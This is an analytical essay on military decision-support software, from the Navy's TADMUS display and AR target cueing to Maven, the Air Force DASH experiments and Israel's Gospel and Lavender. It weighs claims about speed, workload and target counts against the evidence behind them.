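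Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the display that followed. It had six parts, and each one took over something that officers had been carrying in their heads:

- a summary of the selected aircraft, with labelled figures;
- a picture of its path so far, including height and distance, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's;
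- a chart of prescribed actions, such as sending a warning, with the earliest and latest moment at which each would work;
- the evidence for and against treating it as a threat, and the assumptions that each view required;
- a comparison of its behaviour with what is normal for a threat or a harmless aircraft;
- a list of all aircraft in order of priority.

A later version added an arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew of the Vincennes had gotten wrong.

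The designers preferred what they called status displays, which show the current situation, to command displays, which tell the user what to do, because someone who receives only the command "engage" has to work backwards to find out whether it makes sense. They kept the raw data accessible for the same reason, and officers had told them they wanted it before deciding to fire.

The line was less clear in practice. The software labeled each aircraft a threat or a non-threat, and the chart of actions prompted the officer to take them. A prompt helps a crew that has forgotten to send a warning, but it could hurt a crew that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter, because the chart would then show how few seconds remain for each defensive step.

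### What the Navy's experiment measured

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert teams. They focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons. Each team played two scenarios with its usual screens and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping near a coast, with many aircraft and little time. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

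At set moments, the researchers asked each team which aircraft mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, teams named significantly more of the critical aircraft at the early and middle checks. There was no real difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they sent about as many warnings as they did without it.

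The teams also talked less. They requested and reported basic sensor data significantly less often, and they asked for fewer clarifications of an aircraft's speed or height. They still asked just as often where an aircraft was on the map, because the new display was not linked to the map. This makes the result more believable, since questions dropped only for information the display showed.

In the summary of their paper, Morrison and colleagues also credit the display with lower workload, but they report no measurement of workload. Less talk might mean less effort, or it might equally mean that two officers were reading instead of talking. Observers found them attending to the new display in 66 per cent of sampled moments. The officers rated its usefulness highly, at 5.97 out of 7, but that rating does not measure how hard they had to work.

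The results also do not include a count of civilian aircraft that teams fired on. Participants thought the list of evidence would help them avoid such mistakes, but this is only an informed opinion. Defending sooner against a real attacker would have saved lives on the Stark, but whether the same display would have made Rogers wait is a separate question. Testing that would require scenarios in which airliners behave suspiciously, and a record of how many survive.

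The simulator also fed its data straight into the display. On a real ship the data would come from sensors, with gaps and errors, and a neat graphic can make a doubtful figure look reliable. For Flight 655 the key data happened to be excellent, so a height arrow might well have helped. In another incident, the altitude reading may be wrong and a petty officer who disputes it may be right.

The programme later planned to measure mental load properly. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary screens with eight that received both the display and new training. Every member would fill in the Task Load Index after each scenario, and a camera would track the tactical action officer's pupils, which widen with mental effort. This design could show whether the display and training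 worked as a package, but could not by itself show how much each contributed. Five teams had tried the display without the training in 1998, to refine the procedure. The training took more than five hours, so the benefit may come only with practice. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, repeated the findings of 1996 and added that much remained to learn about designing such systems and training people to use them.

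### From a sensor to a marker in a soldier's eye

An officer on a ship can look away from a screen, but a headset or electronic sight lays symbols over the scene a soldier is looking at. A camera, often one that sees heat, records the scene, and software detects, say, the shape of a person in the image. The headset calculates where that person is relative to the soldier's eye and draws a box or an arrow there. The soldier then looks, decides what the marked object is and responds.

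The third step is harder than it sounds. The headset has to know exactly where the soldier's head is pointing, and any error in the angle grows with distance:

sideways error = distance × tan(angle error)

If a headset's angle is wrong by 1 degree, the marker for a person 300 metres away sits about 5 metres to one side. Delay also shifts the marker. If a soldier turns his head at 60 degrees a second and the headset lags by a twentieth of a second, the marker is 3 degrees out, or about 16 metres at that distance. This hardly matters in open desert, but in a street the marker could land on a neighbouring door.

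A cue can appear beside the target, mark something harmless, or be missing where there is a real danger. Soldiers may ignore a misplaced box because they can see the error, but a missing box gives them no visible sign that anything is wrong.

### What cues do to the search for everything else

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and F. Jacob Seagull published the classic experiments on cueing in *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999). Participants looked for targets hidden in a landscape, identified them and gave their direction, while also monitoring information in the display. A cue pointed to some of the targets. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from unexpected targets that were in plain view and had no cue. Wickens and others call this attentional tunnelling. It was weaker when the cue was fixed to its place in the world rather than to the screen,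 and weaker again when participants had the information on a hand-held display instead of a headset.

In *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens tested what happens when cues are sometimes wrong. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were always right in one condition and right 75 per cent of the time in the other. Cues again helped participants find expected targets but led them to miss some of the unexpected ones, which were more important. Participants trusted the unreliable cues less and benefited less from them. They relied on cues more when the scenery was more realistic, so added realism may not be an improvement.

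The cost of tunnelling is easy to overlook in a trial. Suppose a patrol meets 20 enemy soldiers, and software marks 16 of them. If soldiers find 95 per cent of the marked ones and 40 per cent of the unmarked, they find about 17 of the 20. Without any markers they might have found 60 per cent of all of them, which is 12. The average has improved a great deal, and yet each of the four that the software missed has become less likely to be seen. If those four are the ones who know how to hide from a heat camera, the patrol may have made a bad trade. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is the one that Yeh and Wickens found.)

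How accurate a cue must be to help is partly an empirical question. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose a situation. Averaged over many tasks, people did better with an aid than without one when it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, and worse when it was right less often. Whether a system meets that threshold depends on how accuracy is measured. The detector that searched for rare military vehicles in civilian traffic classified about 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but only 15 per cent of its alerts were correct. Soldiers see the alerts, so the 15 per cent figure is the relevant one for them, and it is far below the threshold.

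### The Army's headset in the field

The US Army tried to give soldiers much of this in a headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft built from its HoloLens. It combines night vision and thermal imaging with maps, the positions of friendly soldiers and a view through the rifle's sight. In 2021 the Army announced a production agreement worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

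An infantry unit tested the first version of IVAS in 2022 against the equipment it already had. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the service that buys the equipment, gave the results in the annual report for that fiscal year. On a live-fire range, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Units also accomplished their missions better with the old equipment. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea, and most of those who felt discomfort did so within three hours. They also complained of poor vision in low light, a narrow field of view and trouble telling friend from foe.

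These results are strong evidence against the headset but weaker evidence against cueing, because the test compared whole sets of equipment, and a bad display, a heavy helmet and a clumsy view through the sight all affected the same score. Even a perfect marker will not help soldiers who cannot see well at night. The results do undercut the assumption that putting more information in front of soldiers' eyes makes them more aware. They also show that laboratory tests with seated volunteers leave out the effects of weight, sweat, glare, batteries and several hours of walking.

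The Army had Microsoft redesign the headset and reported that two squads that tried the new version in 2023 found it more comfortable and better in low light. In February 2025 Microsoft and the defence company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the programme. The Army named the next stage Soldier Borne Mission Command, and in September 2025 it awarded prototype contracts of about $159 million to Anduril and about $195 million to Rivet, a smaller company. Anduril showed its own family of helmet displays, EagleEye, the following month. The new name suggests a change of emphasis, from helping soldiers see in the dark towards giving them the kind of information found in a command post, with more symbols on the display and more decisions about what to leave out.

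### Faster, easier or wiser

Advocates of such equipment tend to promise that soldiers will spot threats faster, feel less burdened and understand more. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

The evidence is strongest for detection. Cues reliably help people find the targets they mark, provided the cues are accurate enough, and the Navy's teams recognized the critical aircraft sooner. But this evidence comes from laboratories and simulators, and the first IVAS headset had the opposite result in the field.

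The evidence that cueing reduces workload is much weaker than the popularity of the claim suggests. The Navy claimed a reduction from its 1996 experiment without measuring workload. Cueing plausibly saves effort, since a person who doesn't have to search a hillside has less to do. But that person may then take on a second map, a message feed and a drone, and his commander may see the spare attention as room for more tasks.

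Of the promised benefits, better understanding has the most bearing on whom soldiers shoot, and the Navy's experiment comes closest to supporting it. To agree with five experts about which aircraft mattered, the teams had to do more than spot dots on a radar screen. But the experiment scored how they set priorities, not whether they correctly identified each aircraft. Yeh and Wickens's participants had to identify targets as well as find them, but it is easier to recognize a tank by sight than to tell an insurgent from an angry farmer.

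### A marker that reads "enemy"

Software can detect a person in a camera image. Identifying that person as an enemy also requires knowing which side he is on and what he is doing, and the image gives little evidence of either. If friendly soldiers carry radios that report their positions, the software can treat everyone else as unknown, and a designer in a hurry may show unknown people in red, the colour used for enemies. The display would then mark a shepherd, or a friendly soldier whose radio battery had died, as an enemy.

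The Vincennes had a rule of this kind. As soon as the airliner flew out over the water, an operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy", well before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe argued that the mistaken F-14 label therefore made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an assumed enemy the same way. He meant this as a defence of the crew, but it is also the strongest evidence in the file that a default label can have more effect than a mistaken one. The default left it to the airliner's pilot to show that the plane was not hostile, and he was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

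To address this, the Navy's researchers showed the evidence for and against each label. Officers who tried the display said this worked best when they had time to read the evidence, but they spent most of their time on the quick-look parts. The airliner closed on the Vincennes at five or six miles a minute, and an infantryman who meets someone in a doorway may have two seconds. People therefore have the least time to read the explanation when a wrong label is most likely to kill somebody, and automation bias tends to lead them to accept the label.

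Designers could instead restrict the marker to what the sensor detects, for example "person, 240 metres, seen 8 seconds ago", and leave the colour neutral. A soldier in an ambush would then hesitate for a moment, which armies will dislike, but he would know that nobody had yet decided who the person was. The choice matters even more when the marker is connected to the trigger, as it is in the aiming aids that now select targets for gun crews.

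## Combining reports and proposing actions in a headquarters

A marker in a soldier's sight usually comes from one or two sensors, but a headquarters receives reports from hundreds. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, staffs combined much of this information by hand. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Drew Cukor of Project Maven, who said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are one officer's recollection, not the result of a timed study, but the work was laborious because radar tracks, drone video and written reports sat in separate systems with incompatible formats. Analysts sometimes worked from printouts.

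### Turning many reports into one map

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a bridge, a radar aircraft records something moving on the same road, and a patrol sends a message about a lorry near the crossing. Software first converts all three reports into a common form that states what was there, where, when and how certain the observer was. It then has to work out whether they describe one truck or three.

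A textbook method, which need not be the one in any particular military system, compares the distance between two reports with the error in each:

mismatch = distance between the reports ÷ √(first error² + second error²)

Suppose the video locates a truck to within about 30 metres and the radar locates one to within about 40, which gives a combined error of 50 metres. If the reports are 60 metres apart, the mismatch is 60/50, or 1.2, and the software merges them into one truck. If they are 200 metres apart, the mismatch is 4, and the software keeps two trucks on the map.

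This works well on an empty road but badly in traffic. In a convoy with 50 metres between trucks, the software can pair almost any report with almost any truck. Old reports are even harder to match, because a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre every minute. If the software wrongly merges two trucks, it can attach an ammunition carrier's history to a farmer's truck. If it mistakes two reports of one truck for two trucks, a commander may send a second aircraft to attack a wreck. Even a correct merge can mislead people who miss a change of track number, as the Vincennes's crew may have done.

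Merging reports can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose that one truck in ten on a road carries ammunition, and that a certain kind of report is four times as likely when a truck carries ammunition as when it doesn't. One such report raises the chance from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, and two independent ones raise it to 64 per cent. But if the second report is an analyst's written summary of the video behind the first, the chance is still 31 per cent. A map that marks the truck "two sources" would mislead the officer who reads it. To catch the mistake, the staff need to see the original source of each report.

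### From the map to a weapon

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented platform of this kind. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision puts yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). A user confirms or rejects the label on a box. If the user selects the target, the software lists aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

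Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. Combining the systems removes the need to copy coordinates by hand, which sooner or later leads someone to swap two digits. Over Uruzgan, the remark about children was lost partly because it passed through a long relay of typists and screeners. But a single screen also leaves fewer people who might ask a question.

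The ranking of weapons deserves as much attention as the map. If the software sorts weapons by time to strike, the nearest aircraft comes first, even when its bomb is much larger than the target requires. Designers can add expected civilian harm to the score, but they then have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in that harm. An officer who sees only the finished list may not notice that the designers made this choice.

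Ukraine's Delta builds a similar map but relies far more on reports from frontline units. It grew out of work by volunteer engineers, and in February 2023 the government approved it for use across the armed forces. Soldiers open Delta in a web browser, and a unit that spots a Russian vehicle can mark it on the map for other units to see. Kahn and colleagues group Delta with two other Ukrainian programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, as tools that merge sensor data, answer queries and recommend actions.

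Delta shortens the route from the person who sees something to the person who needs to know, but it gives access to a very large number of people and devices. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta's users fake messages to infect their computers. An intruder could learn where Ukrainian units were and perhaps add false targets. Kahn and colleagues give no measurement of Delta's effect on speed, accuracy or workload, so the figures people quote about such platforms come overwhelmingly from Maven.

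### Twenty people and two thousand

The most famous of these figures is that Maven lets about 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding, checking and prioritizing targets, first in simulations and eventually by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

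Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, but she gives no footnote for her comparison of the 2003 cell with the Scarlet Dragon cell. She also does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the Scarlet Dragon cell was shooting at practice targets. The head counts may not be comparable either, because the figure of 20 for the Scarlet Dragon cell leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and went to the developers to improve it.

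Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, later wrote that units using Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. In Probasco's comparison, however, 100 is the ratio between the sizes of the two staffs. She does not mention time there, so the comparison does not show that the smaller staff worked 100 times faster.

Probasco wrote in 2024 that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency supplied Maven's computer vision, said that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Software can generate that many recommendations even if nobody makes 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. C4ISRNET described the goal as helping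 a single commander through 1,000 decisions, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each.

The efficiency claim is still broadly plausible. If staff spent most of their time collecting data, software that collects it would let a much smaller cell do the work. The exercises support that, but we can't tell from them how often the smaller cell was wrong.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven's supporters point to its pace. The Pentagon announced on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. US Central Command (CENTCOM) put the total at about 6,000 for the first 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and at more than 13,000 in its fact sheet of 6 April. The daily averages below are calculated from these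 totals.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | about 5,000 | about 420 |
| Days 14 to 38 | about 7,000 | 280 |

The pace fell by almost three quarters. Maven was available throughout, so something else must have limited the number of strikes later, such as a shortage of aircraft, bombs or new targets. The first day's pace probably also depended heavily on preparation. Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran* attributes the speed to months of planning and a huge buildup of forces as well as to AI. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the thousand targets were not necessarily the result of AI.

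Comparisons with earlier wars do not show how much Maven added. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq. Cooper may not have meant the number of targets, but if he did, American forces could already strike about half as many in 2003, long before Maven existed, and the tenfold figure is far too high.

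Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, made a narrower claim to Manson. He said AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, which is how advocates describe decision support. His claim could be checked against records of how many detections the analysts rejected and how long they spent on each. Target counts lack this information. They also include any target struck by mistake, so the school hit on the first day could have added to the total.

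They also don't show whether the strikes achieved their purpose. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for military victory. He was criticizing the leaders more than the software, which was built to find targets.

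### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own place in the multi-year budget, so Maven would no longer depend on funding for experiments. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office, and put the Army in charge of future contracts.

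Feinberg wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should become the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. According to tportal's summary of a Reuters report, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets.

The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating fire. (The headline in Tom's Hardware puts investment in the platform at $13 billion, but the article's own $13.4 billion is for AI and autonomy across the whole Pentagon.)

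Use of Maven has grown faster than its budget. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NATO bought a version in 2025, and the Army is adding the system to officer training. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now also uses it for logistics, readiness and budget data.

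Most of those users will never choose a target, and a mistaken count of spare parts harms nobody directly. But as officers come to rely on one screen for supplies, maps and orders, they have fewer separate systems to check it against, whereas a staff with eight clumsy systems could notice when two disagreed.

### Software against officers in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has tried to compare plans from software with plans from people. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants were battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft from radar screens. The Air Force divides their work into 52 kinds of decision, and each sprint focused on one part. Software teams watched the crews work without help, wrote tools in about two weeks, and tested the tools with the crews in simulated battles.

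The task in the second sprint, in July, was to pick the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. This can be difficult because a bomber may need a second aircraft to jam radars, another to supply intelligence, and a data link between them all. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people did alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

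Reports differ on how much faster the software was. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said it recommended options 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to write ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

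Ohlund said the software's error rate was about the same as people's. Claude was more cautious, and said that not all of its plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be bad. A crew needs only one good plan per problem, so the top-ranked plan has to be sound, and the number of options doesn't measure that.

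The task in the third sprint, in September, was to produce whole courses of action, and crews from Canada and Britain joined the Americans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports results that appear very one-sided.

| | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Share of plans judged workable | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

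The comparison favours the software in at least two ways. It sets the best of several tools against the typical performance of the crews. The scenarios also left weather out of the software's data, and organizers announced closed airfields and delays manually. Claude had given weather as the example of what went wrong in July, so the 97 per cent result is not evidence that the developers had fixed that problem.

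The 48 per cent is surprisingly low for trained crews. Perhaps the judges were strict, or the problems were unfamiliar. In July one battle manager had said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' weapons, which appeared throughout the scenarios. Software with data on the range and fuel needs of every ship and missile has an advantage there, and this is the kind of help a tired crew would need most. The Air Force is pleased with the result, but that is no reason to dismiss it.

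Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, called some of the software's plans about 80 per cent solutions and a good starting point. That suggests software could draft a plan and an officer could finish it. But the officer would have to find what is wrong or missing in the draft, and a sensor unsuited to the weather is much harder to spot than a plan that makes no sense.

Little has been published so far about how the tools in these experiments affect workload. Air Force researchers collected workload data in July 2025, but the official account contains no figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, about a later sprint, quotes the lead scientist as saying that a well-designed team of people and software can free up mental resources, but it gives no figures either. One battle manager in July 2025 told DefenseScoop that the tools helped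 because so many tasks arrive at once. That is believable, but it is not a measurement of workload such as a Task Load Index score.

### What language models add

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarize, answer questions and write. The Maven Smart System has used them alongside computer vision, chiefly Anthropic's Claude. Claude's use led to a dispute with the Pentagon, discussed later. CSIS describes tools that let staff ask questions about uploaded documents in ordinary language and build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts work out an enemy's intentions.

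An officer might ask the system which bridges have had military traffic since midnight, get a summary of forty patrol reports, and then request three draft plans for blocking the traffic. The system can make different kinds of errors in responding to each request.

If the database contains no reports of civilians near a bridge, the model may answer that no civilians are there, so the officer needs to know whether anyone looked.

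A model summarizing reports can invent details, which engineers call hallucination, or leave them out. If one patrol report in forty mentions a school bus, a fluent half-page summary about traffic may omit it. An officer can check an invented detail against its source, but an omission is hard to notice because nothing in the summary points to it.

A model that drafts plans may propose a plausible route for a unit that has no fuel. It may also produce a first plan so quickly that the staff spend their time improving it instead of thinking of alternatives.

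*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) focuses on scope, meaning how clearly the developers have defined what a system is for. Engineers can thoroughly test a tool with a narrow scope, such as one that calculates which places a sniper can see from a roof. A "battle buddy" that identifies units, searches documents, drafts plans and sends orders to drones has too broad a scope for that. Probasco and colleagues worry that the battle buddy's conversational manner encourages soldiers to treat it as a companion and use it for tasks nobody has tested it on. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but this does not remove the problem and may worsen it, because an officer who has had many good answers will be more willing to ask about something new.

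A model can summarize what an enemy commander has done, but what he will do tomorrow depends partly on decisions he has not yet made. More data cannot remove that uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny for any tool said to predict what an enemy will do.

Staffs can limit some of these failures by having the software link every sentence of a summary to the report behind it, and by testing each use separately. Organizers watched for hallucinations in the third DASH sprint, and Ohlund said they saw none. He also warned that models may not know military jargon and acronyms. The experiment was short and developers were close at hand, which are probably the most favourable conditions such a tool will meet.

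The Pentagon wants to go further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) covers software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves, and continuing concerns about their power and how to govern them. A drafting tool responds to an officer's question, but an agent could search the data, nominate a target, match a weapon to it and present the result, so the officer might be involved only at the end.

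### Where the load goes

Faster analysis does not speed up the person who approves the result. Suppose that a headquarters takes 100 minutes to handle one target, 80 for analysis and 20 for a person to examine the case and approve or reject it. If software makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 8 minutes, and the whole takes 28. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

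overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (a ÷ s + 1 − a)

where a is the share of time that the software speeds up and s is how many times faster it becomes. Here that is 1 ÷ (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. Human approval, which took 20 per cent of the time, now takes about 71 per cent of what remains. Even instant analysis could not make the process more than five times faster.

| | Analysis | Approval | Total | Approval's share |
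|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 min | 20 min | 100 min | 20% |
| Analysis ten times faster | 8 min | 20 min | 28 min | 71% |
| Whole process ten times faster | 8 min | 2 min | 10 min | 20% |
| Saved time spent on checking | 8 min | 92 min | 100 min | 92% |

A commander who wants the whole process to run ten times faster therefore has to cut approval from 20 minutes to 2. This is a reason to be wary of larger claims. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. If "targeting" includes human approval, a fiftyfold gain is possible only if approval was a tiny part of the work or if people now spend far less time on it.

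The software also shifts the load from the analysts to the officer who approves targets. In the original headquarters, four analysts who each need 80 minutes per target deliver one every 20 minutes, just enough to keep one approving officer busy. With the software they deliver one every 2 minutes. The officer still needs 20 minutes for each and falls behind by nine targets out of every ten. The headquarters can train nine more officers, let cases wait or accept quicker approvals, and in a war quicker approvals are by far the easiest option. The average workload score for the whole staff might improve even as the officer with the gravest job becomes overloaded.

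Even so, approvals need not be hasty. At 20 minutes each, approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would take about 14 officers working at any given time, which a large headquarters could provide. The first day of the Iran campaign therefore does not by itself prove that approvals were careless, particularly if staffs had examined many of the targets beforehand. Giving a thousand recommendations an hour the same scrutiny would be much harder, since it would take more than 300 officers working at once.

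A headquarters could instead keep to 100 minutes per target and spend 92 of them checking. Advocates of decision support often promise something like this, and the software allows it. But the Pentagon chooses to publish targets per day and recommendations per hour, and those figures look better when a headquarters spends less time on each target. The number of cases that reach the approving officer also depends on how high a score someone requires before calling a person or building a possible target, and software can now calculate the scores too.

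## Scoring people and buildings as possible targets

Membership in an armed group, unlike a truck, cannot be seen on camera, so software that proposes people as targets has to infer it from records, such as whom a person phones and where he sleeps, and expresses the result as a score. Someone then picks a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list of possible targets. The best-documented case is Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Most of the documentation comes from unnamed Israeli officers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of what they said.

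### From records to a score

An army that wants to score a population first needs records on nearly everyone in it. Engineers turn these records into features, which are facts that a computer can compare, such as how often a person changes phones. They also supply a list of people whom intelligence officers already believe to be members of an armed group. The software finds the features that are more common among those people than in the rest of the population, and gives a high score to anyone who shares many of them.

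Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, described such a "target machine" in a book published under a pen name. His examples of incriminating features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, according to *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine.

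The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak think that Israel's software uses a method known as positive-unlabeled learning, as Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. The name means that the engineers have examples of members but no examples of confirmed non-members, because intelligence services do not certify people as civilians. The software can therefore learn only how the people on the known list differ from everybody else, and everybody else includes members whom nobody has discovered. A textbook correction, which need not be the one Israel's engineers chose, is

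chance of membership = share on the known list ÷ share of all members that the list covers

In a group of 1,000 people with similar records, 50 (5 per cent) might be on the list of known members. If the list covers a quarter of all members, each person in the group has a 20 per cent chance of being a member. If it covers half, the chance is 10 per cent. The list's true coverage is unknown because the intelligence service cannot know how many members it has missed.

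The correction also assumes that the known members are a fair sample of all members, which was probably not true in Gaza. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives, the people the software was supposed to find.

War can also change how well a feature predicts membership. Suppose that in peacetime 20 per cent of members and 2 per cent of other people change phones within three months. If 2 per cent of people are members, a change of phone raises the chance that someone is a member to about 17 per cent. Then bombing starts, people flee and lose their phones, and the figures become 50 and 40 per cent. A change of phone now raises the chance to only about 2.5 per cent, but software that uses the peacetime figures will still calculate about 17 per cent.

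These figures are invented, but the worry they illustrate is common. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the Human Rights Watch researchers did not have full access to Lavender's inputs. They could therefore show that its features were weak evidence, but not how heavily the software weighted them.

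Few armies could copy the method. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Defense One (2024) that Ukraine cannot build something like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's whole population. Israel has such data on Gaza.

### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest description of it. Soldiers use the Gospel to search a huge store of intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts, and hundreds of algorithms supply it with predictions. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said this cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst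 then examines the suggested target, and a senior officer adds it to a "target bank", a list of approved locations.

The fabric search is the most convincing example of decision support, because it spares people a tedious job and a second analyst can look at the same photograph and disagree.

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. By 2 November 2023 the military had announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, about 460 a day since the war began. The software could not have found all of these at Kohavi's rate, so either it had become several times faster or many of the targets came from the bank that analysts had built up over years. The people who spoke to the Post said that the bank ran low and that the Gospel refilled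 it.

The Israeli military claims that the Gospel has helped it find enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics replied that the system was unproven. As with the strikes on Iran, the number of targets is not enough to determine who is right.

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officers said the army often bombed people there because surveillance could easily link a person to a house. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because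 the number of attacks had fallen.

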